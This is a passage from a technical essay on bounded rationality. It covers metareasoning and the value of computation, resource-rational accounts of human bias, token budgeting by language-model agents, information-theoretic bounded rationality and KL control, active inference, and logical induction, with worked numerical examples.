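for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. Here $n$ measures the complexity of the environment, $V^*$ is the worst result in any environment of that complexity, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times as fast.

This weaker standard allows more general results. For example, a designer who doesn't know the deadline can have the machine run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, the first four runs take $15/4 = 3.75$ seconds, so the 8-second program's answer is ready for any deadline between 4 and 8 seconds. The same reasoning covers every later interval, so the designer needs a machine at most four times as fast to make up for not knowing the deadline.

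But a factor of four can matter a lot. In the shop, using day-old stock figures halved the highest stable gain. Asymptotic bounded optimality shows that a design is broadly sound, but the designer still has to check whether it is fast enough on the actual machine.

### When to stop thinking

A program can also decide how long to compute while it runs, which researchers call metareasoning. It usually does this by estimating the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

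Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, analyse a model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose success is worth €100 and the agent has two plans. Plan A works half the time. Plan B has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The agent can simulate plan B as often as it likes, at €5 a time. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations, its estimate of B's success rate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

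At the start, both plans are worth €50. One simulation will move the estimate for B to 2/3 or 1/3, with equal probability. If the estimate rises, the agent will choose B, worth €66.67. If it falls, the agent will choose A, worth €50. The average is €58.33, so the simulation raises the expected value of the choice by €8.33. It costs €5, so it is worth running.

Suppose it succeeds. Another success would raise the estimate for B to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2. Plan A wouldn't be better than B in either case, so another simulation can't improve the choice, and the agent should stop and take B.

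If simulations cost only €1, the second one becomes worth running, even though it can't improve the choice by itself. There is a 1/3 chance that it fails, and after one success and one failure, a third simulation would be worth €5 minus its €1 cost. A 1/3 chance of gaining €4 is worth €1.33, more than the second simulation's €1 cost. An agent that looks only one computation ahead would miss this and stop too early.

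Hay and colleagues proved that whenever such a short-sighted agent keeps thinking, doing so is optimal, and that the best strategy in this problem never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations, where $\lambda$ is A's success rate and $c$ is the cost of a simulation as a fraction of the prize. That allows at most two simulations at €5 each, or 22 at €1 each. Other problems have no such limit. If the agent knew that B succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, successes and failures might keep balancing out, and it could be right to continue past any given number of simulations, though very long runs are very unlikely.

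Simulating a plan differs from trying it in the world because a bad plan takes no more computation to simulate than a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that Go programs had nevertheless selected their simulations using rules designed for real trials, which steer an agent away from options that look poor. Hay and colleagues instead based their rules on the value of computation, and these did better in Go and on simple choice problems.

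### Thinking about how much to think

To find out that the second simulation was worth €1, we had to compute what might happen after it, and that computation could easily cost more than the 33 cents it gains. In this model, the time needed to find the best strategy grows in proportion to $1/c^2$, so making simulations five times cheaper makes the planning about 25 times longer. An agent could first work out whether the planning is worthwhile, but this also takes time, so the agent would have to work out whether that is worthwhile too, and so on without end.

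The regress affects the proposal of the statistician I. J. Good, who defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian object that the agent may need a great deal of computation to choose the best deliberation for each decision. Their own definition avoids this because the designer compares finished programs beforehand, so the agent spends no computation on the comparison. A bounded-optimal program may use a crude stopping rule without checking whether it is the right one, if a better rule would take too long to run.

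In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues nevertheless list the regress as a problem for bounded optimality, which they say can only be an approximation. They define the term more loosely, to include agents that optimise their own thinking. The objection is sound against such agents but not against Russell and Subramanian's definition, although a designer with limited time may still fail to find the best program.

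The objection becomes serious again for an adaptive agent that redesigns itself, because it must spend its own time on the designer's work. Bhui and colleagues conclude that any decision system needs an inflexible core where thinking about thinking stops. In people, slower processes such as development and evolution may have supplied this core. In a program, it could be a fixed limit on the time spent on redesign.

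### Explaining people's mistakes

Psychologists use the same idea to describe how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that researchers first specify the problem the mind has to solve, the procedures it could use and the resources each procedure requires. The researchers then derive the procedure that best balances accuracy against resource use and compare it with what people do.

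One application is anchoring, the tendency to estimate a number by starting from an initial guess and adjusting it too little. Suppose someone's first guess is 20 units off, each adjustment halves the error, and the person loses €1 for every unit of error that remains. If an adjustment costs €1 in time and effort, the best choice is to make four and stop 1.25 units off, since a fifth would save only 63 cents. If an adjustment costs €4, the best choice is to make two and stop 5 units off. The remaining bias towards the first guess then results from a sensible decision to stop.

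Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this prediction in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2017), with two experiments that varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. The researchers concluded that anchoring may reflect rational use of limited time. The direction of these effects supports the prediction only modestly, because people who always stopped adjusting somewhat too early could show the same pattern.

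### Is everything optimal at some price?

A critic can object that this kind of explanation can make any behaviour look optimal. If someone stops 5 units off, we can call it optimal by assuming that an adjustment costs between €2.50 and €5. If they had stopped 10 units off, we would have assumed a higher cost. The same objection applies to programs, since any program is bounded-optimal on a machine that can run nothing else. This is a version of the complaint that everything maximises some utility function, except that here we choose the costs and constraints, rather than the utilities, to fit the behaviour.

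Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the costs before making the prediction. Suppose we infer from the person's first estimate that an adjustment costs between €2.50 and €5, and then double the penalty to €2 per unit of error. Every cost in that range now implies exactly one more adjustment and a final error of 2.5 units. If the person still stops 5 units off, the explanation has failed. A researcher could add a new cost, such as boredom, to account for the result, but would then have to measure boredom independently and make a further prediction.

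The objection has less force for software because anyone can measure its running time and memory use. A theorist still has to decide which quantities to penalise. One widely used alternative to running time is relative entropy, which measures how far an agent's behaviour departs from its default.

### Rules that fit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues give up optimisation, and so avoid the question of how to account for the time and computation a decision takes. They consider a simple rule rational if it suits the environment in which the agent uses it, and call this ecological rationality.

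Suppose a shop compares two suppliers on punctuality, price and reputation, in that order of importance. Supplier A is more punctual, while B is better on price and reputation. If the shop uses the rule "take the best", it considers only the most important point on which the suppliers differ, so it picks A. If it uses "tallying", it counts the points in each supplier's favour, so it picks B. A is better by 4 to 3 if the three points deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, but B is better by 2 to 1 if they deserve equal weights, so neither rule is rational in every case.

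These rules save effort, and Gigerenzer claims they can also be more accurate than elaborate ones. A shop with few past deliveries to learn from would estimate the weights badly, and a rule that ignores the weights avoids those errors. Bhui and colleagues show how a Bayesian could accept this, because both rules approximate Bayesian inference for an agent with extreme prior beliefs about how much the points matter.

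Researchers can compare two such rules without listing every possible program or deciding how much to penalize thinking. But they learn only which of the two did better, and a third rule might have done better than both. They also have to explain how an agent picks a rule in an unfamiliar environment. If it does so by reasoning about the options, the regress starts again.

### Language models on a budget

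An operating system can stop a program that exceeds a time limit, but it cannot represent whether continuing would be worthwhile. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource use as a recurring failure of AI agents and argues that these agents need budgets tied to their goals.

One approach is to stop reasoning once it will no longer change the decision. In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a small program that reads an agent's reasoning as it appears and stops it once the agent seems likely to take the action it would take after reasoning in full. In a simulated online shop, this cut a Qwen model's reasoning tokens by 42% with similar success. The training treats the fully reasoned action as the right one, so the method saves time but doesn't aim to correct mistakes.

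Stopping is harder when several tasks share one budget, because time spent on one is lost to the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams with a fixed number of tokens for the whole paper. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order. The table shows how the number of tokens spent on a question correlated with its position in the exam, its difficulty and its points:

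| Questions in exam | Position | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones, almost regardless of how many points each question was worth. When the hardest questions came first and were worth least, the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek V4, scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Telling the models to plan made them work on more questions but not on more valuable ones. In the 20-question exams, all seven models would have scored higher, by 5 points on average, if they had answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. Part of this difference may be due to distraction from the other 19 questions in the prompt. In the five-question exams,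 the models' own division of the tokens was on average slightly better than an equal one.

Most of those models were small. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems. Each model had a budget of either 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. They compared each model's score with the score it would have got from the best division of the same budget among the problems, which they calculated afterwards from its separate attempts at each problem. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In programming without tools, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 problems out of six on the 20% budget, against 1.88 with the best division.

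That comparison probably overstates the waste. No model could know its success rates in advance, and each rate came from only five attempts, so the calculation favours problems on which the model was lucky. An experiment with three of the models gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues let them use tools, kept the budget tight and made them look at every problem before taking a second step that counted against the budget on any of them. Programming scores rose for all three, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2.60 problems to 4.10. But in mathematics and abstract reasoning, the same rule lowered four of the six scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Running code soon shows whether more work on it is likely to help, so the agent can estimate the value of further computation, but a brief look at a mathematics problem reveals much less.

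A program isn't bounded-optimal if another does better on the same machine in the same class of environments. The programming result shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro's default way of dividing its effort isn't bounded-optimal, at least for contests of this kind. Working through problems in order may still suit the single questions on which developers usually test their models.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which computation to do next. In tests with three leading models on four benchmarks, it beat ordinary agents in every matched comparison at the main budgets. But it used more of its budget than they did, so some of the gain may come from doing more computation rather than choosing it better. Comparing agents that use the same number of tokens, rather than agents with the same budget, would separate these two effects.

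## Can one equation cover both choice and feedback?

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun built a theory of bounded rationality that penalises an agent for departing from its default, meaning what it would have done without thinking. Their equation describes a perfect maximiser at one extreme and pure habit at the other, and with suitable numbers it also produces the feedback rule that kept the shop's stock near 200. The theory's main weakness is that it usually takes the default behaviour and the size of the penalty as given.

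### The price of leaving a default

Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability that an agent takes action $a$ by default, and $p(a)$ the probability after it has thought. The relative entropy between them is

$$D(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

This is zero if thinking changes nothing. If the default is a coin toss between two options and the agent ends up always taking the same one, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The agent described by Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, picks the $p$ that makes

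$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

as large as possible. $U(a)$ is the utility of an action, and $1/\beta$ is the price of one unit of relative entropy, so information is cheap when $\beta$ is large. Physicists use an expression of the same form for systems at a fixed temperature, and researchers have borrowed their name for it, free energy.

The logarithm comes from comparing deliberation to a random search. An agent that draws options at random until it hits a target needs 100 draws on average if the target makes up 1% of the options. Ortega and colleagues require the cost to depend only on the target's share of the options, to rise as that share falls, and to add up over stages, so that narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those, has the same total cost as narrowing them to a hundredth in one step. Only a negative multiple of the share's logarithm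 meets all these conditions.

To find the best $p$, we add a multiplier $\nu$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

$$U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for $p(a)$ gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

So the agent multiplies each option's default probability by $e^{\beta U(a)}$, then divides by the sum of these products, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting these probabilities into the objective shows that the problem's value to the agent is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$.

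Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the default is even. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are $0.5e \approx 1.36$ and 0.5, so the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.73, it pays 0.11 for information, and the problem is worth 0.62. The table also shows an agent whose default favours the worse option nine times out of ten:

| $\beta$ | Better option chosen, even default | Value, even default | Better option chosen, 10% default |
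|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 50% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.62 | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.72 | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.86 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.93 | 99.96% |

As $\beta$ grows without limit, both agents become perfect maximisers. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) uses this limit to recover the textbook theory of consumer demand. Economists treat a certain symmetry in how demand responds to prices, once the buyer is compensated for lost purchasing power, as a sign of utility maximisation. Bhandari shows that average demand has this symmetry at every $\beta$, and the proof relies only on the exponential rule, whatever quantity stands in for utility. Finding the symmetry in a program's average demand therefore does not by itself show that the program is rational.

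### Choosing by sampling

An agent can follow the rule without computing $Z$. It draws an option from its default, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(a) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available, and otherwise draws again. This is a random version of Simon's satisficing. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. By their formula, an agent with $\beta = 10$ inspects 19 policies and gets a utility of 0.89 on average, compared with 0.33 for a random pick. With a billion policies it would still need only 19 draws, because the number of draws depends on the proportion of good options. If one policy in a million were worth 1 and the rest nothing, an agent would need a $\beta$ of 13.8 and about 500,000 draws to find it half the time.

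The procedure has to know $U^*$ in advance, and it doesn't make the best use of its draws. An agent that inspected 19 policies and kept the best would average 0.90. The difference is small here, but it shows that relative entropy doesn't measure computing time. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to the time and memory a program uses. An agent that follows the exponential rule perfectly may therefore fall short of bounded optimality on its own machine.

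The theory addresses the regress of thinking about how much to think by having the agent pursue utility until its resources run out at a moment it can't foresee. The agent never weighs utility against the resources that deliberation uses, but an outside observer describes the interrupted result as a trade-off between them.

### One pattern of choice, several explanations

The equation accounts for two common features of behaviour. Choices become less random as the stakes rise, and an agent with a strong habit needs a larger $\beta$ or a larger gain to overcome it. But the equation doesn't specify which computations the agent runs or what value $\beta$ takes. Only the product $\beta U$ affects the choice probabilities, so doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ leaves them unchanged. An observer who sees someone take the better option 73% of the time therefore can't tell whether that person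 has a strong preference and little capacity or a weaker preference and more capacity.

$\beta$ does not have to be read as capacity. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) shows that the information cost is equivalent to an imaginary adversary who changes the payoffs and incurs a penalty for doing so. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the adversary lowers the better option from 1 to 0.62 and raises the worse one from 0 to 0.62. The agent is then indifferent between the options, and choosing the better one 73% of the time is a hedge against the adversary. A fast program that guards against errors in its payoff estimates could therefore behave exactly like a slow program that treats its estimates as accurate.

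Relative entropy is also only one possible cost. Ortega replaces it with other measures of the distance between two distributions, each of which produces a different pattern of randomness, and recovers the measure from simulated choices by varying the payoffs. The form of the cost can therefore be tested, at least when the experimenter controls the payoffs. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) assign separate costs to the complexity of an agent's decisions, its assumptions about the environment and its belief updates. They stress that these costs can be inferred from behaviour only if the researcher fixes some parts of the model beforehand.

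### A default that the agent works out

Economists have a version of the theory that derives the default. In rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, an agent can learn anything about the state of the world $x$ before it acts, but pays for what it learns. The usual cost is the mutual information between state and action. This is the average relative entropy between what the agent does in each state and what it does overall. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give the solution:

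$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{U(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{U(b,x)/\lambda}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, and the default $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ across all states. The agent also chooses this default, so it depends on the payoffs and on how likely each state is. An employer who expects most applicants to be weak will lean towards rejection before reading a file. A manager who could charge any price may find it best to alternate between a regular price and a sale price, because telling finer differences apart isn't worth the attention. But an agent must already know the probability of every state to work out such a default, and $\lambda$ is still a free parameter.

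In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the theory on students who saw red and blue balls on a screen and chose between bets on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. In one experiment with two bets, 28% of students picked a certain bet when it was the better of the two. Adding a third bet raised that share to 56%. A new option can make an old one more popular if it makes counting worthwhile, but not if choices vary only because people's tastes vary randomly.

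Another experiment rewarded correct answers with percentage points of a chance to win a prize, and varied the number of points. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. Of the 52 participants, 81% showed no significant violation of the general theory, which allows any cost of information. But under the specific cost that produces the exponential rule, the logarithm of the odds of being right must grow in proportion to the reward. A person who is right 67% of the time at 5 points should therefore almost never be wrong at 95. Averages over different people can mislead, but individual accuracy also tended to rise too slowly. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the rule predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8.

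People also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. Mutual information doesn't account for this, because it treats all states with the same payoffs alike. The experiments support the idea that people ration attention according to its benefits, but they are evidence against using mutual information to measure how hard it is to tell states apart.

### The shop's feedback rule again

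The same equation can describe a feedback loop. Suppose that the shop's default price, without intervention, follows a bell curve around €12 with a standard deviation of €1. If the program shifts the curve by $v$ euros, the relative entropy is $v^2/2$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty for the shift is $50v^2$, the same as the penalty on price swings in the owner's original cost function. If the equation also penalizes squared stock errors as before, the average price the program chooses follows the shop's original feedback rule, with its gain of 0.1. As $\beta$ rises, the gain approaches 0.2, the value that would remove the whole expected stock error in one day. As $\beta$ falls to zero, so does the gain, and the program ignores the stock.

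The price still varies around this average, with a standard deviation of about 70 cents. A bell curve allows jumps of any size, so the equation sets no firm limits on the stock. An engineer who needs such limits must restrict the price and prove stability separately, for instance with a Lyapunov function.

Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen developed the general method, which researchers call KL control after another name for relative entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $p_0(s' \mid s)$ describe how a system moves from state to state when left alone. The controller may choose other transition probabilities, but pays for the relative entropy between them and $p_0$. Applying the formula for the value of a problem at every step gives

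$$V(s) = r(s) + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{s'} p_0(s' \mid s)\, e^{\beta V(s')}$$

This is a Bellman equation with no maximum in it. If we write $z(s)$ for $e^{\beta V(s)}$, it becomes

$$z(s) = e^{\beta r(s)} \sum_{s'} p_0(s' \mid s)\, z(s')$$

which is linear, so a computer can solve it much more easily. In return, the designer has to assume that the controller can set the transition probabilities directly and that relative entropy is the right cost of control. A robot arm with a weak motor may satisfy neither assumption. The randomness also has a different meaning here. As Ortega and colleagues point out, it comes from the system's own passive motion in KL control, and from the agent's limited capacity in their theory.

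### Planning as inference, and its trap

The exponential rule has the same form as Bayes's rule, with $p_0$ as the prior and $e^{\beta U}$ as the likelihood. In control as inference, the programmer treats the exponential as an actual likelihood by adding an imaginary event, "success", to every step, with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. The program then computes which actions it would probably have taken if every step had succeeded, so it can plan with algorithms written for statistical inference.

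Taking the assumption of success too literally makes the agent overoptimistic. Suppose one option pays 0.6 for certain and the other pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. With an even default and $\beta = 5$, the sure option has a weight of $e^{3} \approx 20$. Assuming success gives the gamble a weight of $0.5e^5 + 0.5 \approx 75$, so the agent gambles 79% of the time, although the gamble pays less on average. This happens because the calculation raises the probability that the coin pays 1, as well as changing the probability of each choice.

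If we average over the coin first, the gamble's weight is $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, and the agent takes the sure payment 62% of the time. Ortega and colleagues build this correction into their theory by giving each point in a decision tree its own $\beta$. A $\beta$ near zero at a coin toss produces an ordinary average, while a large negative $\beta$ makes the agent plan for the worst outcome, as it would against an opponent.

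### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Developers use the same formula when they fine-tune a language model with rewards for good answers. They usually subtract a penalty for relative entropy between the new model and the original. The default is therefore something they can inspect, namely the model before fine-tuning. In the ideal solution, each text's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled. (Papers in this field often write $\beta$ for the size of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.)

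Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the penalty matters because maximising reward alone drives the model towards producing only its highest-scoring text, while the penalised version updates the original model on the evidence that the reward provides. But the formula describes the best possible result of training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which explicit penalties gained more of the measured reward at a given distance from the original model, but no more of the true reward it was meant to represent. Stopping training at that distance did about as well.

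### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues apply free energy to perception as well as action. Suppose an agent has a model $p(o,s)$ of how hidden states $s$ produce observations $o$, and holds beliefs $q(s)$ about the hidden state. Its variational free energy is

$$F = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

The relative entropy term is zero when the agent's beliefs match what Bayes's rule prescribes. An agent that lowers $F$ by changing its beliefs brings them closer to that match, which is perception. Researchers call the other term, $-\ln p(o)$, surprise. It is large when the observation is improbable under the model, and the agent can reduce it only by acting to change what it observes. $F$ is also the negative of the free energy that Ortega and Braun's agent maximises when $\beta$ is 1, the default is the prior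 belief and the utility is $\ln p(o \mid s)$.

In active inference, as this theory is called, goals take the form of expected observations. A thermostat of this kind would hold a distribution $p(o \mid C)$, where $C$ stands for its preferences, that makes readings near 20°C probable. To compare plans, it needs the observations it would make in future, so it computes an expected free energy for each policy $\pi$. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies the theory to household energy use, writes it in two equivalent ways. One adds the gap between predicted and preferred observations to the ambiguity of the observations. The other is easier to connect to earlier problems:

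$$G(\pi) = -\,\text{information gain} - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o \mid C)\big]$$

The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state, and $\ln p(o \mid C)$ acts as utility. The agent favours policies with low $G$, again by an exponential rule.

The pricing program could find out which of two demand curves was right only by moving its price away from €12. A day at €13 would leave the stock at 205 units under one curve and 210 under the other, instead of 200. If the program considers the curves equally likely and sales are free of noise, that day gains it $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of information. If its preferences over stock follow a bell curve centred on 200 units with a standard deviation of 10, the trial lowers expected log preference by 0.31, which is less than the information gained, so the program runs it. With a standard deviation of 5, the reduction is 1.25,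 and the program keeps the price at €12.

This solves Feldbaum's problem of mixing probing with caution approximately, and is much easier to compute than the exact solution. But it values information at a fixed rate, regardless of how useful it is to the agent. On the shop's last day of business, the program with the wider preferences would still charge €13 to learn about a demand curve it will never need again. In the Bellman equation with beliefs in the state, information is worth only as much as it improves later decisions.

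*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues for active inference as an engineering approach. Robots usually have separate objectives for perception, control and learning, and the paper contrasts this with using a single free energy for all three. This unification needs extra assumptions, because expected free energy doesn't follow from variational free energy alone. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that minimising $F$ leads to planning based on expected free energy if the designer adds suitable priors to the model, including some that favour informative policies, so the agent's curiosity is something the designer assumes.

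### The dark room

An agent that only tries to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because its observations would be almost perfectly predictable. Critics think this refutes the idea that animals only avoid surprise, since animals explore, play and look for food.

Friston and other defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's own model. An animal's model assigns a high probability to being fed, warm and active. If it assigns hunger pangs a probability of 1%, each one has a surprise of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, and an animal that stays in a dark room soon has many of them. Expected free energy adds another reason to leave, because an agent learns nothing more from a room it already knows.

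The reply works, but it makes the explanation depend on which observations the animal expects. These expectations can't be ordinary predictions. A person with a fever who has measured 39°C all day should predict 39°C again, but in the theory they take medicine because they still expect 37°C. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the mathematics in *Distributional Active Inference* and explicitly replace the predicted distribution of observations with a desired one. They say the desired distribution plays the role of the reward function in reinforcement learning. An animal that stayed in the dark room could also be minimising free energy if it preferred darkness.

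Critics call the free energy principle too general to test. If a theorist may choose the expected observations after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour counts against the principle, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. Friston accepts that the principle itself can't be falsified and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. Researchers can still test a particular model if they fix its preferences and hidden states in advance. That is a fair defence of the principle as a way to construct models, but a successful prediction then supports the model and gives little evidence about whether another framework would have done worse.

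### A contest with reinforcement learning

Comparing performance directly avoids some of these difficulties. Akgül and colleagues, who are sympathetic to active inference, say that it has so far brought no major practical gains over the best reinforcement learning, and that most attempts have rederived known exploration methods. Their algorithm groups similar states in a compact internal representation and learns the whole distribution of future rewards for each action, so it doesn't need to simulate the environment.

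The first test was in a grid world where position in two dimensions was visible but a single hidden dimension determined what happened. As the distance to the goal grew, two standard methods stopped reaching it, while the new algorithm still did. When the environment had no such hidden structure, the new algorithm did no better than ordinary distributional learning.

They also ran it on 19 robot control tasks. On the seven that involved simulated soft robots, they ranked four algorithms by how quickly they learned, repeating each task ten times. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.5 for the new algorithm, 2.0 for a version without the active inference component, and 2.9 and 3.2 for two established methods. The version without the component is the most informative comparison, because the two are otherwise the same. Ranks don't show how large the advantage was.

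The result is also only limited evidence for active inference. The algorithm's preferences are the usual rewards under another name, and it explores by adding random noise to its actions, which worked better than the entropy term in the active inference objective. Its success is evidence that compact representations help an agent learn, but it doesn't show whether an agent should value information for its own sake.

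## What can be required of an agent that is never logically omniscient?

An agent that can't work out a remote digit of $\pi$ should treat it as random, but expected utility theory gives it no reason to. Penalties for time or information affect how much the agent thinks, but don't determine what it should believe about mathematics it hasn't done. Two theories address this problem by judging an agent over an endless series of problems. Logical induction sets a standard for beliefs, and the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents sets one for choices. A computer can meet both standards, though neither gives a right answer to any single question.

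### Mathematical beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays €1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds some proved sentences to a list, and the reasoner publishes new prices at which it has to buy or sell shares. The reasoner must anticipate what the theorem prover will eventually prove.

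The customers are traders, programs that place orders in response to the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Because no one yet knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far don't rule out by simple logic. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, are bounded below but not above, so that it risks a limited amount but can gain without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

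A market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents fails this test. A trader can buy one share a day, and if the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked €5 and gains 50 cents on every later share. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or disproves. If one sentence costs 20 cents and another 30 cents, and the list includes a theorem that at least one of them is true, a trader can buy a share in both for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least €1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this matters because a market that paid out only on proofs would merely predict what is provable. In a logical inductor, the prices of a sentence and its negation approach a total of €1 even if neither has a proof.

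The logical induction criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books, which only a logically omniscient agent could fully obey. A logical inductor may make mistakes, such as giving different prices to two equivalent sentences, but it can't keep making mistakes forever if an efficient program could find them and profit from them at limited risk.

### What follows if nobody can profit

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the prices lacked the property being proved.

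For example, the price of each sentence has to converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat this forever, never risking more than 40 cents. An agent that only updates on each theorem it proves has no guarantee of convergence.

Prices also have to reflect patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes much longer than the last and no general proof exists. A trader can buy a share in "run $n$ outputs 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 95 cents, collect €1 when the theorem prover finishes that run, and buy again. To avoid losing money this way, a logical inductor has to learn to price the $n$th sentence close to €1 by day $n$, however long the run takes.

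The same kind of argument applies to the digits of $\pi$. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out remote binary digits whose frequency of 1s differs from one half, then the price of "this digit is 1" must approach 50 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit on average by buying or selling such shares. This justifies the coin-toss belief for a reasoner that has had enough time to learn.

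Sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents", could cause a contradiction. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share is too cheap. Otherwise the sentence is false and the share is too expensive. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. As $n$ grows, the price of such a sentence approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 50 it is on.

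Continuity also makes it possible to construct a logical inductor. The algorithm lists the efficiently computable traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single fund, with less weight on traders further down the list. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices exist each day at which the fund can't gain anything, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the fund gains at most $2^{-n}$ euros on day $n$, so it never gains more than €1 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, so no trader can.

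This search is far too slow for practical use. It is also impossible to compute in general how long the price of a provable sentence will take to approach €1. Anyone who could do so would be able to decide whether any given sentence is provable by waiting until that day and checking the price, but no algorithm can decide this for every sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation a task needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) nevertheless presents logical induction as one answer to the question of what probabilities an agent should give to unproved statements.

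### Good beliefs are not enough to act on

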